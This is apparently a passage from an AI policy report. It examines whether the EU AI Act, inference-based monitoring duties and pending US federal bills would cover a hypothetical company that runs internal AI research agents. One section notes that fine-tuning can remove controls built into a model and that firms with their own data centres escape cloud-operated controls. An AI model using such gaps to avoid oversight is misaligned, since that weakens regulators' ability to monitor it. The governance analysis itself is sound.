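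However, the same recital exempts a model that a company uses for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product" or service to others, if nobody's rights are affected. A company whose agents are building its next commercial model could hardly claim this exemption, since the research is essential to the product. The example company has a much better claim if it sells nothing. Article 2(6) also contains an exclusion for scientific research, which Pistillo would limit to systems developed and used only for that purpose. Kwon and Casper agree that the Act probably reaches commercial AI research, but they take much of their argument from Pistillo's paper, so their agreement adds little independent support.

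Location may matter more than any of this, because the company is in California and the Act requires some connection with Europe. Pistillo describes a connection that a foreign company could easily create by accident, by running research agents abroad and sharing their results with staff in the EU, who use them there. Article 2(1)(c) would then cover the agents as a system. It is less clear that sharing the results would also place the model on the European market.

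Even a covered company might tell regulators little about a model it hasn't released. According to Kwon and Casper, the Code requires detailed model reports when a company places a model on the market. For an unreleased model, regulators would mainly receive a high-level account of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. Recital 97 might extend the detailed reporting requirement to unreleased models, but only if regulators and courts accept Pistillo's reading of it.

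### Duties attached to inference

Ansari classifies twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that fifteen rest on technology that major companies already run commercially. The rating applies to the underlying technology, not to a finished system of regulation. It is also largely one person's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

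For research agents, the important question is who controls the monitoring. Ansari distinguishes between the developer of a model, the company that runs it, the person who uses it and anyone who fine-tunes it. The example company fills all four roles. Ansari finds that the mechanisms work when the company running the model cooperates, and that fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model. Controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning, such as those operated by a cloud company that rents out the chips, but a firm with its own data centre has no cloud company to operate them.

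The compute thresholds don't count inference, but Kwon and Casper note that the EU's Code lists increased inference compute and access to new tools among the changes that can require a company to update its report on a model. If the example company doubled the compute its agents used on each task, it could have to update the report even if the weights had not changed. This may be the closest thing to an inference trigger now in use.

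Kwon and Casper also suggest a limit on cumulative inference, beyond which a company could not go without meeting its obligations. A limit of 10^24 operations would give the example company less than three days:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about 2.9 days

A firm with 2,000 agents on a model of the same size would have about 290 days. The rule would separate large programmes from small ones without anyone having to define "extensively". If it counted only internal use, it would also exclude chatbots used by millions of people. Kwon and Casper concede that such a limit might not track risk closely, and it would count payroll work along with research. However, officials could check a total against the company's chips more easily than they could check a description of what the agents were doing.

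### Federal policy in December 2026

No federal law requires the example company to report its agents. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice, since the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July. Either way, a system triggered by a planned release has no obvious point at which to examine a model that the company never releases.

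Congress is considering three main AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The paper compares the bills mainly by these powers, not by how large a model or developer has to be for a bill to apply.

The FRONTIER Act initially varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), which describes the version of 23 July. A forerunner, the Great American AI Act, used a threshold of $500 million in revenue for the previous year, according to ArcaMax. Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

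Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The example company releases nothing, so that requirement would not stop its agents from working. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had the same weakness. According to Kwon and Casper, it would have required developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on unapproved deployment applied only once a model left the developer's custody.

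Of the three, only the draft SAFE AI Act has reported terms that clearly reach the example company's kind of work. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before "internal or external deployment", in Hashim and colleagues' words. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, could also make companies limit how fast capabilities grow and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a company might make as much progress in those 18 months as it previously made in about three years.

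### Whether to keep the compute threshold

The best reason to keep a compute threshold is that officials need a way to identify the companies that the other triggers apply to. They cannot ask companies they have never heard of to run capability tests or report on internal use. Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter for this purpose, and Ansari keeps it as a way to screen models before other checks. When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute figure does well on the first two criteria. It is imperfect on the third, but outsiders can verify it more easily than a company's own account of what its agents can do.

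The case for dropping the compute filter is that it misses some models. Later tests cannot catch them, because nobody runs those tests on a model the filter has exempted. The example company could do all its research with its student model, or with a model trained by the better method. If a test of research spending already identifies the companies that matter, adding a condition based on each model's compute mainly gives those companies a way to avoid regulation.

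That argument is strong against SB 53's design, which requires a developer to pass both the compute threshold and the revenue test before it must report on internal use. It is much weaker against a law that requires only one of two conditions. Suppose a law covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or spent more than $500 million a year on research into general-purpose AI. The example company would be covered even with no revenue, and would still be covered if it replaced its base model with the student. A newcomer with one very large model and a small research budget would also be covered, but only by the compute threshold.
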